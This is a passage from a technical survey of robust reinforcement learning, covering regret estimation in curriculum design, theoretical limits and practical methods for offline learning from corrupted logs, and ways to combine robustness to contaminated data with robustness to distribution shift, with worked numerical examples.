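Noise can inflate a regret estimate based on the highest recorded return. Suppose a level is impossible, but the scorer wrongly records a success in 1% of runs. After 100 runs, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. After a false success, the highest return is 1 and the average is about 0.01, so the estimated regret is about 0.99. A solvable level where the policy succeeds half the time gets only 0.5. Learnability handles this case better, giving the impossible level about 0.01 and the solvable one 0.25. But if the scorer recorded false successes half the time, the impossible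 level would also get 0.25.

Mead and colleagues propose an estimate of regret called *maximised negative advantage*, which can detect a missed opportunity even in a run that fails. At each step, the method adds the reward so far to the predicted future return. It takes the highest total as an estimate of what a better policy could have achieved, then subtracts an estimate of what the current policy achieves. Suppose the predicted return rises to 0.8 when a policy picks up a key, but the policy then earns nothing. The estimated regret is about 0.8, before the method averages over the steps of the run and over shorter stretches of it.

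If the value function is too optimistic, an impossible level can also get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the policy has never solved. This rule also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard, and a single false success on an impossible level would presumably disable the safeguard for that level.

In mazes where the policy sometimes had to find a key and unlock a door, prioritised level replay performed extremely poorly with either standard estimate of regret. With the new estimate, it outperformed the other existing methods tested. The paper's own level generator, which builds each maze while the policy explores it, did better still, especially in larger mazes, but took about four times as long to train. Selecting levels by learnability did poorly here, perhaps because learnability depends only on whether a run succeeded.

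Yuan and colleagues score each new level by making a trial update and measuring how far the policy's parameters move, which avoids estimating regret. For a small step of size η along the gradient, the expected gain in return is approximately the squared length of the parameter change divided by η. On test mazes unlike the training ones, the method's interquartile mean score was 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for the strongest alternative. However, random errors in the reward also move the parameters. The average squared length of a noisy update includes the variance of the noise, so a level could score highly even if the policy can learn nothing from it.

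*TRACED* (2025) estimates regret by adding the error in predicting the environment's next state to positive value loss. In theory, this brings the estimate closer to true regret if the added term has the right weight.

All of these methods estimate regret from the recorded reward, so a more accurate estimate would also find wrongly rewarded levels more reliably. ACCEL could then fill its store with edited copies of those levels.

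### Regret that training cannot reduce

Learning can stall even when regret is measured exactly and the rewards are correct. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the policy but have the goal in opposite arms. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. The policy can only guess, so its average return is 0 and its regret is 1. Ordinary mazes, where the policy could still improve, have a regret of at most 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret therefore chooses each T-maze half the time and never chooses an ordinary maze. The policy satisfies minimax regret even if it performs badly in every ordinary maze. The paper calls this *regret stagnation*.

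Stagnation also weakens the protection against goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when levels are only partly observable, the bound on a policy's loss in deployment grows by the difference in unavoidable regret between the worst levels and the deployment levels. If the T-mazes are in the set, this difference can be 1, so minimax regret no longer rules out a mouse that ignores the cheese in ordinary mazes. Wrong rewards can have the same effect, as in the earlier example with lookalike mazes, where the conflicting rewards left a recorded regret of ½ that no policy could avoid.

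The refinement proposed in the 2024 paper holds the policy's behaviour constant in the situations that arise in the highest-regret levels, then minimises the largest regret over the remaining levels. It repeats this until it has covered every level. Each round keeps the original guarantee and cannot increase the largest regret among the levels that remain. In the example, the policy would keep guessing in the T-mazes and then learn to solve the ordinary mazes. Covering every level is infeasible in a large environment, so practical versions must stop earlier.

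Selecting levels can also mislead a policy about facts it cannot observe. Suppose the goal is in the left arm of 90% of the T-mazes the policy will meet in deployment. Always turning left would succeed 90% of the time, but a teacher that presents left-goal and right-goal mazes equally often can train the policy to guess, which succeeds only half the time. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) uses the term *curriculum-induced covariate shift* for this kind of distribution shift, which the training method itself creates.

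Training may also stagnate because the policy's network loses its ability to learn. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) studied prioritised level replay in Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex setting, the method kept prioritising levels with low learnability and low success rates. At the same time, the network's parameters grew, its internal representations became less varied, and its value function became worse at ranking outcomes.

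The researchers then limited how large the parameters could grow and trained the value function to predict a distribution over ranges of return instead of a single number. Success rates rose in every setting without additional practice or a change to the rule for choosing levels. In the most complex setting, limiting parameter growth accounted for most of the improvement. These results show that a level whose estimated regret stays high may still be learnable by a network with these changes, though they do not prove that parameter growth caused the stagnation.

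## How much corrupted data can offline reinforcement learning withstand?

Offline reinforcement learning trains only on logged data, so it cannot revisit a situation to check a doubtful reward, as is possible when training in the environment. In the worst case, it withstands very little corruption, and a longer log does not help. But in tests on simulated robots, some methods kept most of their performance with 30% of the records corrupted. Most of the difference comes from where the corruption falls, and some comes from features of the datasets that happen to help.

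### Why more data does not remove the damage

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved the main limit for a *linear Markov decision process*, where d numbers called features describe each combination of situation and action. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, and so is the probability of each possible next situation. Every run lasts H steps, and H is called the *horizon*. A problem small enough to write out as a table is a special case with one feature per combination, so five situations with four actions each give d = 20.

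Each record in the log holds a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. The opponent may adversarially corrupt a fraction ε of these records, as defined in the first section. By the theorem, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of H·d·ε with a probability above 1/4, however the data were collected. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the best possible return is at most H, and the opponent can destroy a fraction of that return on the order of d·ε.

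The reason is that the opponent can concentrate its changes. Suppose the log contains 20 combinations equally often, so each supplies 5% of the records. An opponent who may alter 1% of all records can alter only records of one combination and corrupt 20% of that combination's data. Suppose also that rewards are 0 or 1, and that in the log action A averages 0.6 and action B averages 0.5. If the log is uncorrupted, A is better by 0.1. But if the opponent changed a fifth of A's rewards from 0 to 1, A's true average is 0.4 and B is better by 0.1. The log is the same in both cases, so any choice loses 0.1 in one of them. If the same choice comes up at each of ten steps, the policy loses 1 out of a possible 10. A larger log doesn't help, because even with a billion records, a fifth of A's rewards could be false.

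This attack changes only the rewards. The opponent needs to know only which combination is rare and does not have to see individual records. The careless clinicians in the hospital example unintentionally produced a similar pattern, because most of their errors fell on patients over 75.

The error of a robust estimate of a single average need not grow with the number of dimensions, but a policy depends on many separate averages, and the opponent can target the weakest one. Once the number of features, d, reaches 1/ε, the theorem rules out any useful general guarantee. At 1% corruption, that happens with only 100 features, far fewer than a neural network uses.

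### A robust method, step by step

The defence that Zhang and colleagues analyse is *robust least-squares value iteration*. It works backwards from the end of a run:

1. Split the log at random into H parts, one for each step.
2. Begin after the last step, where the future return is zero.
3. For each record in the current part, add its reward to the estimated future return from its next situation. This sum is the target.
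4. Fit the targets as a weighted sum of the features, with a regression method that tolerates a fraction ε of arbitrary records.
5. Subtract a penalty where the data are thin, and limit the result to the range of possible returns.
6. In each situation, choose the action with the highest value. Use that value as the future return for the step before, and go back to step 3.

The random split makes the proof easier, and practical versions can leave it out.

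The method's protection depends on coverage. Under *uniform coverage*, the log contains some data in every direction of the feature space. The amount in the least covered direction is ξ, which in a table is the share of records for the rarest combination. With this coverage, the method needs no penalty in step 5, and its regret is at most of order H³·ε/ξ if data is unlimited and rewards are moderately noisy.

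ξ can be at most 1/d, and at that value the upper bound becomes H³·d·ε. This matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H², which is 100 for ten-step runs. If ε is larger than ξ, there is no useful guarantee, because the opponent can replace all the data in the least covered direction.

Few real logs cover everything. A weaker condition requires only that the log cover some good policy, and the *relative condition number* κ measures this coverage. In a table, κ is the largest ratio between how often the policy reaches a combination and how often the log contains it. If the policy takes some action in 20% of its steps and the log contains it in 1% of its records, κ is at least 20. Under this weaker condition, the penalty in step 5 is necessary, and the bound grows with √(κ·ε), so cutting the corruption to a quarter only halves the bound. The guarantees for corrupted preference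 comparisons depend on coverage in a similar way.

With enough data and little corruption, the method comes close to the best policy that the log covers well, even if the log does not cover the optimal policy. This is because the policy used for comparison does not have to be optimal.

### Why the learner has to know ε

The penalty must be large enough for the actual corruption, so the builder needs to know ε or a good upper limit on it. Uniform coverage removes this requirement. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without full coverage, no algorithm can both learn the best policy from clean logs and stay safe on corrupted ones.

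The proof uses a choice between two actions, such as two drugs. In the log, 1% of patients received drug A and all of them recovered, while the other 99% received drug B and half of them recovered. Drug A may always work, or it may never work and an opponent allowed to change 1% of the records may have rewritten all of A's. An algorithm that learns the best policy from every clean log has to choose A, because this log may be clean. If the opponent rewrote A's records, choosing A lowers the recovery rate from 50% to zero.

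A builder who knows that 1% of the records may be false can choose B, although this gives up a perfect cure if the log is accurate. The builder cannot tell from ε whether the log is accurate, but can tell that there is too little evidence for A to rely on it.

An online learner can settle the matter by giving drug A to a few dozen new patients. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier online method that works when ε is unknown, as long as it has an exploration policy with adequate coverage. An offline learner's closest substitute for exploration is some data from a trusted source. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier on a small vetted set and uses it to give more weight to recorded runs that resemble the vetted ones. The method doesn't require knowing how the poisoning works. For the two drugs, though, a vetted set would help only if it included patients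 who took A.

### Giving rare records less weight

The bound for partial coverage grows with √ε, which is much larger than ε when corruption is rare. If 0.01% of the log is corrupted, √ε is 1%, a hundred times larger. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound that grows in proportion to the corruption. It measures corruption by its total size ζ, so a few large errors can count as much as many small ones.

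Ordinary regression minimizes the sum of squared errors. In *uncertainty weighting*, Ye and colleagues first divide each record's squared error by a number that grows with the record's *uncertainty*, which measures how much two value functions could disagree about that record while nearly agreeing on the log as a whole. In a linear problem, the uncertainty is roughly one over the square root of the number of similar records. A record that resembles thousands of others keeps its full weight, while a record of a rare situation counts for less. Corruption does the most harm in rare situations, so the weighting limits how much each unit of corruption can change the fit.

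The weights and uncertainties depend on each other, so the method starts with equal weights, computes the uncertainties, updates the weights and repeats until no weight changes by more than a factor of two. Ye and colleagues prove that these approximate weights limit the effect of the corruption well enough.

In a linear Markov decision process, corruption then adds regret of order d·ζ/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. This matches the lower bound's dependence on both the dimension d and the corruption level ζ, whereas the earlier bound grew with √ζ. The attacks differ slightly, however, because Zhang and colleagues' opponent alters a finished log, while Ye and colleagues' interferes during data collection, so a false next state changes the rest of the run.

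The learner must still know ζ. It is also somewhat unclear how much coverage the result needs. Ye and colleagues describe their condition as coverage of a single good policy, but Tran and colleagues later listed the bound under uniform coverage in a comparison of results. In experiments on corrupted datasets, a practical version with neural networks roughly doubled the performance of the best earlier uncertainty-based method.

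### When there are more features than records

These guarantees assume far more records than features, but modern representations often have more features than records. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) study problems where only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and the learner does not know which. Under partial coverage, their bound grows with √(s·κ·ε), while the comparable earlier bound grows with √(d·κ·ε). If 20 of 10,000 features matter, the new bound is about 22 times smaller.

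The backward method works poorly in this setting. It needs a separate penalty for each combination of situation and action. Without knowledge of which features matter, the penalties must account for errors in all of them, and they become so large that the guarantee is meaningless. Tran and colleagues instead use an *actor-critic* method, in which a critic estimates the value of the current policy and an actor improves the policy in response. This avoids a separate penalty for every combination. Even with clean data, halving the regret bound takes 16 times as many recorded runs.

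Computation also limits accuracy. The most accurate regression method considered has a squared error of order ε, but it has to search through subsets of features, which is infeasible for large problems. A fast alternative has a squared error of order √ε. At 1% corruption, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

### What an online learner can do

An online learner chooses its own data, and theorists bound its cumulative regret over T rounds in terms of the total corruption C, the sum of the sizes of all changes to the observed rewards. In a *linear bandit*, where the learner repeatedly chooses among actions with d features and the true rewards follow a fixed rule, the best achievable regret is of order d√T + d·C. With 20 features, a million rounds and C = 1,000, each term is 20,000, or 0.02 per round. This rate holds against a *strong* opponent, who sees the chosen action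 before corrupting its reward. A *weak* opponent has to commit to a change for every action beforehand. The difference matters most when the true rewards can also change arbitrarily from round to round. Standard algorithms for that case divide the observed reward by the probability of the chosen action, so a strong opponent can wait for an action with a probability of 1% and shift that action's estimated reward by 100 for each unit of corruption. In October 2026, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) improved the best bound for this case from √(d³T) + d·C to d√T + d·C, apart from logarithmic factors. The algorithm needs C as an input, and for general sets of actions it is too slow to be practical. For problems with several steps and an unknown environment, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs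 with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) proves a regret bound of order U + √(U·C) when the losses are random apart from the corruption, where U grows only with powers of log T.

### Corrupting states, actions, rewards and dynamics

Experimental results are more encouraging. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used logs from three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". Another agent produced the logs while learning, so they contain both clumsy and skilled behaviour.

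In each test, the researchers corrupted one element in 30% of the records. The element was the situation, the action, the reward or the next situation, which they call the dynamics. Random corruption added noise of one standard deviation. Adversarial corruption used an optimizer to find harmful changes of limited size, except for rewards, where it reversed the sign. The trained policies then ran in a clean simulator. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert:

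| Method | Score, random corruption | Loss compared with clean data | Score, adversarial corruption | Loss compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| Robust IQL | 60.0 | 17.0% | 56.2 | 22.0% |

EDAC and MSG were among the strongest methods on clean data. Both train a group of value functions and lower the estimated value of actions for which the functions' estimates differ. Behaviour cloning's performance fell almost not at all under random corruption, but it was already low on clean data because the method copies clumsy and skilled behaviour alike.

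*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) estimates the value Q of each recorded action and a reference value V for each situation. It then trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, giving each one a weight of exp(β·(Q − V)). With β = 1, an action worth 1 more than the reference gets a weight of 2.7, and an action worth 1 less gets 0.37. A corrupted value distorts these weights, but the policy still learns only from actions in the log. A method that searches for the highest-valued action can choose one that nobody took and whose estimated value is wrong. Yang and colleagues removed parts of IQL in turn and found that the copying step contributed more to its robustness than its way of estimating values.

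IQL broke down when the next states in the data were corrupted, scoring 1.3 on the hopper task when the corruption was random. The target for an action's value is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so a false next state can make the target very wrong. These errors were heavy-tailed, and a squared-error loss lets a few enormous errors dominate the fit.

*Robust IQL* makes three changes:

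- It rescales every measurement of the situation to a common range, so that no single large number dominates.
- It replaces the squared error with the *Huber loss*, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With a threshold of 1, an error of 10 pulls on the fit no harder than an error of 1.
- It trains several value functions and uses a low quantile of their estimates. IQL trains two and takes the lower. That penalises corrupted records, on which the functions disagree more, but with false next situations the repeated minimum drags the estimates down without end. A quantile allows a milder penalty.

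Each change helped in a test that corrupted all four elements at once, and the Huber loss helped most. On data with randomly corrupted next states, the changes raised the hopper's score from 1.3 to 51.5 and the walker's from 17.7 to 78.2.

Robust IQL still handled corrupted situations poorly. On the half-cheetah with random corruption of this kind, it scored 27.3, while plain behaviour cloning scored 33.4. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) found that robust algorithms still failed when situations, or several elements together, were corrupted. They suspect that corrupted data lead training to solutions that stop working after a tiny change in the network's parameters. They therefore searched for parameters whose close neighbours also fit the data, which improved both IQL and Robust IQL.

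Results at one corruption rate may not hold at another. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of recorded actions with random ones. On a task with a cube, its method performed best at every rate. On a maze task, the older method ReBRAC did better than it at 20% and 30% but worse at 40%.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Offline reinforcement learning can produce good policies even when every reward is corrupted. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced all the rewards in standard logs with zeros, random numbers or their own negatives. They trained about 16,000 policies with five methods. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often outperformed both the recorded behaviour and behaviour cloning, and sometimes beat policies trained on the true rewards.

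Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. Offline methods assign low values to anything outside the log, which trains the policy to stay inside it as long as possible. In the hopper's log, recording stops when the robot falls, so the long runs are the good ones.

Suppose a full run lasts 1,000 steps, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the negated reward for hopping is −0.5 per step. Staying upright for the full run earns −500. Falling after 100 steps earns only −50 in the log, but a fully pessimistic method assumes −1 for each of the 900 unrecorded steps, which brings the total to −950. The policy therefore learns to stay upright. A slower hop would earn a higher negated reward, but if the log contains only fast hopping, the policy cannot slow down without departing from the logged behavior.

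When training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the records that mark a fall as the end of a run. With those records, a method would add nothing for the missing 900 steps in the example, and −50 would look better than −500.

The effect depends on data in which staying close to the logged behaviour means behaving well. Some of the test logs had a *length bias*, meaning that longer runs were better. Others came from experts, so they contained little bad behaviour to imitate. Without either, the effect mostly disappeared. Logs from many different policies contained bad ways of surviving as well as good ones, and training on them with wrong rewards usually produced worse policies than training with true rewards. Every run in the half-cheetah's logs has 1,000 steps, so there is no length bias, and policies trained on wrong rewards were mostly no better than behaviour cloning. The choice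 of method also mattered. CQL, a popular method, failed almost completely on the walker with wrong rewards.

These findings complicate the advice to collect the most varied data possible. Varied data improve the guarantees against corrupted records, but when the rewards are wrong, they also give the policy more ways to maximize those rewards. A log biased towards bad behaviour can also lead to a bad policy even when the rewards are correct.

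The same bias makes benchmarks hard to interpret, since a method may look robust to corrupted rewards because it barely relies on them. Li and colleagues recommend training each method on wrong rewards as well as true ones. If a method scores 85 with true rewards and 80 with negated ones, the rewards contributed little. This concern applies less to Yang and colleagues' tests, because they used the varied kind of log, with little or no length bias.

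### Weighting robot demonstrations by their consequences

Many robot developers have no rewards in their logs. They take a policy pretrained on data from many robots and continue training it on recorded actions, which is a form of behaviour cloning. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method for making this further training less sensitive to bad records.

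A separate scoring network sees a situation and the recorded action. It has to pick out what really happened next from a set of outcomes, the rest of which come from other records. If the real outcome is easy to identify, the record gets more weight. The score is

T = log(p · m)

where p is the probability the scorer gives to the real outcome and m is the number of candidates. The weight is exp(T/β), limited to the range from 0.25 to 4. Take 100 candidates and β = 1.5. A scorer that is guessing gives the real outcome 1%, so the weight is 1. At 10% the weight would be 4.6 and the limit reduces it to 4. At 0.2% it is 0.34. Because of the limits, no record can count more than 16 times as much as another. Without them, success rates fell even on clean data, by 2.3 and 6.5 percentage points on two simulated benchmarks.

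The researchers then corrupted the training data for the same two benchmarks. LIBERO is a set of 40 manipulation tasks that the standard policy almost always completes, and RoboCasa has 24 more varied kitchen tasks. The table gives the fall in success rate, in percentage points:

| Corruption | LIBERO, standard | LIBERO, reweighted | RoboCasa, standard | RoboCasa, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
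| 25% of runs cut short | 6.7 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| Wrong instructions for 20% of runs | 3.5 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Both, plus noisy actions in 30% of runs | 12.9 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 9.8 |

With all three corruptions, the success rate on RoboCasa was 36.4% after standard training and 45.8% with reweighting. On clean data the difference was small, and standard training did slightly better on LIBERO.

Tests on real robots used ordinary mixed data without planted errors. Across 12 tasks, reweighting raised success from 60.8% to 67.1% when each robot had its own policy, but with 240 trials per method, that difference could be due to chance. When one policy learned from all the robots and both simulators, success rose from 50.0% to 63.8%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Pooling different sources also hurt the behaviour cloning policies trained on mixed demonstrators, so reweighting may be most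 useful when data comes from different sources.

The score measures whether an action has a recognisable effect, not whether the effect is good. A saboteur who always knocks the cup off the table would produce very recognisable outcomes, and the method might well give those records extra weight. None of the three planted corruptions tests this.

### How robust methods compare in late 2026

The broadest recent comparison is Chen, Hu and colleagues' *RobustRLlib* (October 26, 2026). It combines 17 robust methods and six standard ones in one software library and tests them under 273 configurations of disturbances, such as sensor noise, altered friction and delayed actions. The disturbances occur after training, so the benchmark measures how well the methods resist distribution shift, not how well they learn from a corrupted log. Its offline methods do not include Robust IQL.

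Robust methods outperformed standard ones on average, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest of four disturbance levels to 5.1 at the most severe. Most of this lead came from online methods. Offline robust methods usually scored close to the standard algorithms they were built on. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed logs may not cover the disturbed conditions, and that the caution offline methods need may also limit their gains.

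A method's intended purpose was a poor predictor of its strengths. One online method built to resist false observations also performed best when actions were disturbed. Under several disturbances at once, even the strongest online and offline methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores.

### Where theory and experiment disagree

At 30% corruption, the lower bound rules out any useful general guarantee for problems with at least four features. Yet Robust IQL lost 17% of its score at that rate on much more complicated robot control problems. Both results can be right because the lower bound describes the worst problem and the worst attack. Yang and colleagues spread their random corruption over the whole log, so most records of any common situation stayed correct. Even their adversarial changes were limited in size, while the attacker in the theorem can write anything and targets the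 rarest action.

Yang and colleagues' own theorem does not explain the result either. According to the theorem, corruption adds an error of order √(ζ/N) to IQL, where ζ is the total corruption and N is the number of records. This error vanishes as N grows only if ζ grows more slowly than N. If 30% of the records are always corrupt, ζ grows in proportion to N, and the error does not vanish.

The theorems and experiments also conflict on pessimism. The theorems rely on it when coverage is poor, yet EDAC and MSG, two of the most pessimistic methods, lost the most performance in the experiments. The penalty in the theorems is added to a robust regression and accounts for ε, whereas EDAC and MSG estimate their uncertainty from the corrupted log itself and assume the recorded transitions are correct. The survival instinct has the same limitation, because staying close to the log protects a policy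 from bad rewards only if the situations and actions in the log are sound.

The theory also implies that corrupted rewards alone can ruin a policy, yet Li and colleagues got good policies from rewards that were entirely wrong. Their logs still contained information about good behaviour in the length of the runs or the absence of certain behaviours, which the corruption did not change. The lower bound has to cover problems where no such information exists.

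Simulated tests also give researchers a clean environment for scoring the finished policy, which a hospital or a car maker does not have. The methods' rankings changed with the corrupted element, the corruption rate and the dataset, so a builder with only a corrupted log has little basis for choosing among them. An experiment closer to the theorems would corrupt 1% of the data, all of it on the rarest useful actions, in a log without length bias. The methods that withstood 30% scattered noise might do much worse in that experiment.

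## Can one method protect against both contamination and distribution shift?

Methods for learning from corrupted logs reduce the influence of records that fit badly. Training for distribution shift usually increases their influence, because a badly fitting record may come from a small group that becomes common after deployment. One method can protect against both problems only if it uses information besides how well each record fits. Researchers have built several such methods but have tested most of them on prediction tasks, such as classifying photos, and few on policies.

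### Why the two kinds of protection conflict

A model's *loss* on a case measures how wrong it is there. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training data. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) instead looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[loss(θ)]

where Q can be any distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. In effect, an imaginary opponent picks the worst plausible deployment conditions, and training prepares for them.

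One common version lets the opponent keep any fraction α of the cases and discard the rest. The opponent keeps the cases with the highest loss, so training minimises the average loss over those cases, called the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). If a group makes up at least α of the data, its average loss cannot exceed the CVaR. A low CVaR therefore means a low average loss for every such group, even if nobody recorded group membership.

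Suppose a dataset has 100 cases. Ninety are common cases with a loss of 0.2 each, five are real minority cases with a loss of 1 each, and five are corrupted cases with a loss of 3 each. Ordinary training gives each case a weight of 1%. CVaR with α = 5% gives each corrupted case a weight of 20% and every other case a weight of zero, so the model learns only from the corrupted cases.

The usual defence against errors is *trimming*, which means discarding the cases with the highest loss before doing anything else. Its effect depends on how many cases the builder trims and on whose loss is highest:

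| Cases trimmed first | Worst five remaining cases | Their average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corrupted | 3 |
| Top 5 | Minority | 1 |
| Top 10 | Common | 0.2 |
| Top 5, if the minority's loss is 4 instead of 1 | Corrupted | 3 |

In the original example, trimming five cases works, but trimming ten deletes the minority, and the low loss on the remaining cases makes the method appear to have succeeded. If the minority has a loss of 4, even trimming the right number of cases deletes the whole minority, and CVaR then trains the model on the errors.

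No rule based only on the losses can avoid this. Two datasets can have identical losses, with the five highest coming from errors in one and from a minority group in the other. The rule must treat both datasets the same way, so it is wrong about one of them.

*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels. The models' confidence stayed well calibrated for the majority group as long as fewer than 25% of the labels were wrong, but even low error rates affected calibration for the minority group, which made up 30% of the data.

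*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) studied a method meant to help minorities by retraining on the cases a first model gets wrong. As label noise increased, mislabelled majority cases drowned out the real minority cases in the retraining set. Giving the first model a noise-tolerant loss did not solve this. If a model has learned the right rule, its predictions will not match the wrong labels, so the mislabelled cases still end up in the retraining set.

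### What can tell a minority from an error?

*Group labels* show which cases belong to the minority, and *Group DRO* uses them to minimise the highest average loss of any labelled group. But they do not show which records within a group are wrong. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Group DRO with wrong labels on Waterbirds, a set of images in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a classifier can do well on average by looking only at the background. Group DRO's accuracy on its worst group was 90.6% with the original labels and 52.2% with 30% of the training labels flipped.

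A likely reason is that the groups depend on the bird labels. If someone mislabels a landbird on land as a waterbird, the image appears to belong to the rare group of waterbirds on land. A 30% error rate among 1,000 images of landbirds on land would add 300 false members to a group that might have only 50 real ones.

Jo and colleagues' own method, POTER, uses *trusted samples* as examples of clean cases. These come from a small validation set with correct class and group labels. POTER builds a reference set drawn mostly from the rare groups and compares each training image with reference images of the same class. The comparison uses *optimal transport*, which finds the way to turn one set of points into another with the least total movement. Each image gets a score f for how much it adds to the mismatch between the two sets, and a training weight proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ controls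 how uneven the weights are. A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird looks unlike the trusted waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight.

POTER does not use the loss, and its worst-group accuracy was still 85.3% with 30% of the labels flipped. When Jo and colleagues flipped 60% of the labels in the minority groups only, accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 7.5% for a method that corrects labels using similar images. However, they do not resolve how to handle a group that is missing from the trusted set.

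Trusted samples also help when corrupted values look ordinary. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) studied errors that stayed within the normal range of the data. With 60% contamination, the Huber loss and ordinary squared error both had a test error of about 0.76, while training on a small audited sample alone gave about 0.37. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) recommends spending a limited labelling budget on the quality of the trusted set. In its tests, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels outside the trusted set were wrong.

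*A bound on ε*, the fraction of cases that are corrupted, limits how much to trim. If at most 5% of the cases are corrupted, trimming 10% must delete good ones. The bound does not show which cases are bad, but Zhang and colleagues proved that offline reinforcement learning generally needs one.

*Assumptions about the clean data* can rule out some explanations for a high loss. If no real group could have a loss above 2, the five cases with a loss of 3 must be errors. Most theorems assume only that the clean data or their losses are not too spread out.

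### Trimming first, then training on the worst cases

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) combines trimming with DRO for data without group labels. The researchers first tested DRO on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend within two years. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated even though its loss fell steadily. After the researchers removed the 1,000 worst-fitting of the 5,049 training records, DRO became accurate and stable. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, which badly damaged DRO again but barely affected ordinary training. The label flips are stronger evidence than the removals that errors caused DRO's problems, because the removed records may have included correct ones for people who were hard to predict.

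DORO assumes Huber contamination. It considers every distribution P′ that could be the clean part of the training data and uses the one with the lowest DRO risk:

DORO risk(θ) = min over P′ of DRO risk(θ; P′), where P_train = (1 − ε)·P′ + ε·P_other

Training with the CVaR version repeats four steps on small batches of data:

1. Compute the loss of every case in the batch.
2. Ignore the fraction ε with the highest loss.
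3. Average the loss over the worst fraction α of the rest.
4. Adjust the model to reduce that average.

A case that the model ignores early in training can count later, once its loss has fallen.

The researchers also tested DORO on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photos of faces, and on CivilComments, where it is to recognise toxic comments. The table gives accuracy on the worst group:

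| Training method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |

DORO beat plain CVaR on all three datasets, though only slightly on COMPAS. Part of its advantage may come from having an extra setting, ε, to tune. In one test on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.5% and fell when ε was larger. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so trimming 1% could remove it entirely.

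DORO trains without group labels, but these results still depended on them because Zhai and colleagues used validation data with group labels to choose the best version of each model. They also tried several ways of choosing without group labels, and none was satisfactory.

They prove that the worst group's loss on clean data is at most the larger of two numbers: three times the DORO risk, and

(3σ/α)·√(ε/(1 − ε))

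where α is the smallest group's share of the clean data and σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss there. In the 100-case example, α is 5/95 and σ is at least 0.30. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee a minority loss below about 3.9, although the actual loss is 1. It also holds when trimming deletes the minority, because a minority with a very high loss makes σ larger and the guarantee weaker. So the theorem does not show that DORO can find the minority.

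Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) extend the same idea to models that predict how long patients will survive, in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*. Their method adjusts two sets of weights, one to reduce the influence of likely errors and one to emphasise the hardest remaining cases. It cannot simply sort the losses, because in these models one patient's loss depends on the other patients.

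In a simulation, 90% of the training cases came from one group, 8% from another and 2% were outliers. The score was the share of patient pairs that the model ranked correctly, and guessing would score 50%. On its worst group, the standard model scored about 55%, while the new method with ε = 5% scored nearly 70%. With ε = 0, the new method's results swung widely during training. The test was favourable to a method that relies on loss, because the outliers probably had higher losses than the minority group. The minority differed from the majority in the effect of one of two risk factors, while the outliers reversed and doubled both effects. On real breast cancer data with planted outliers, the worst-group score of a linear model rose from 50% to 61%.

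### Treating the two problems separately

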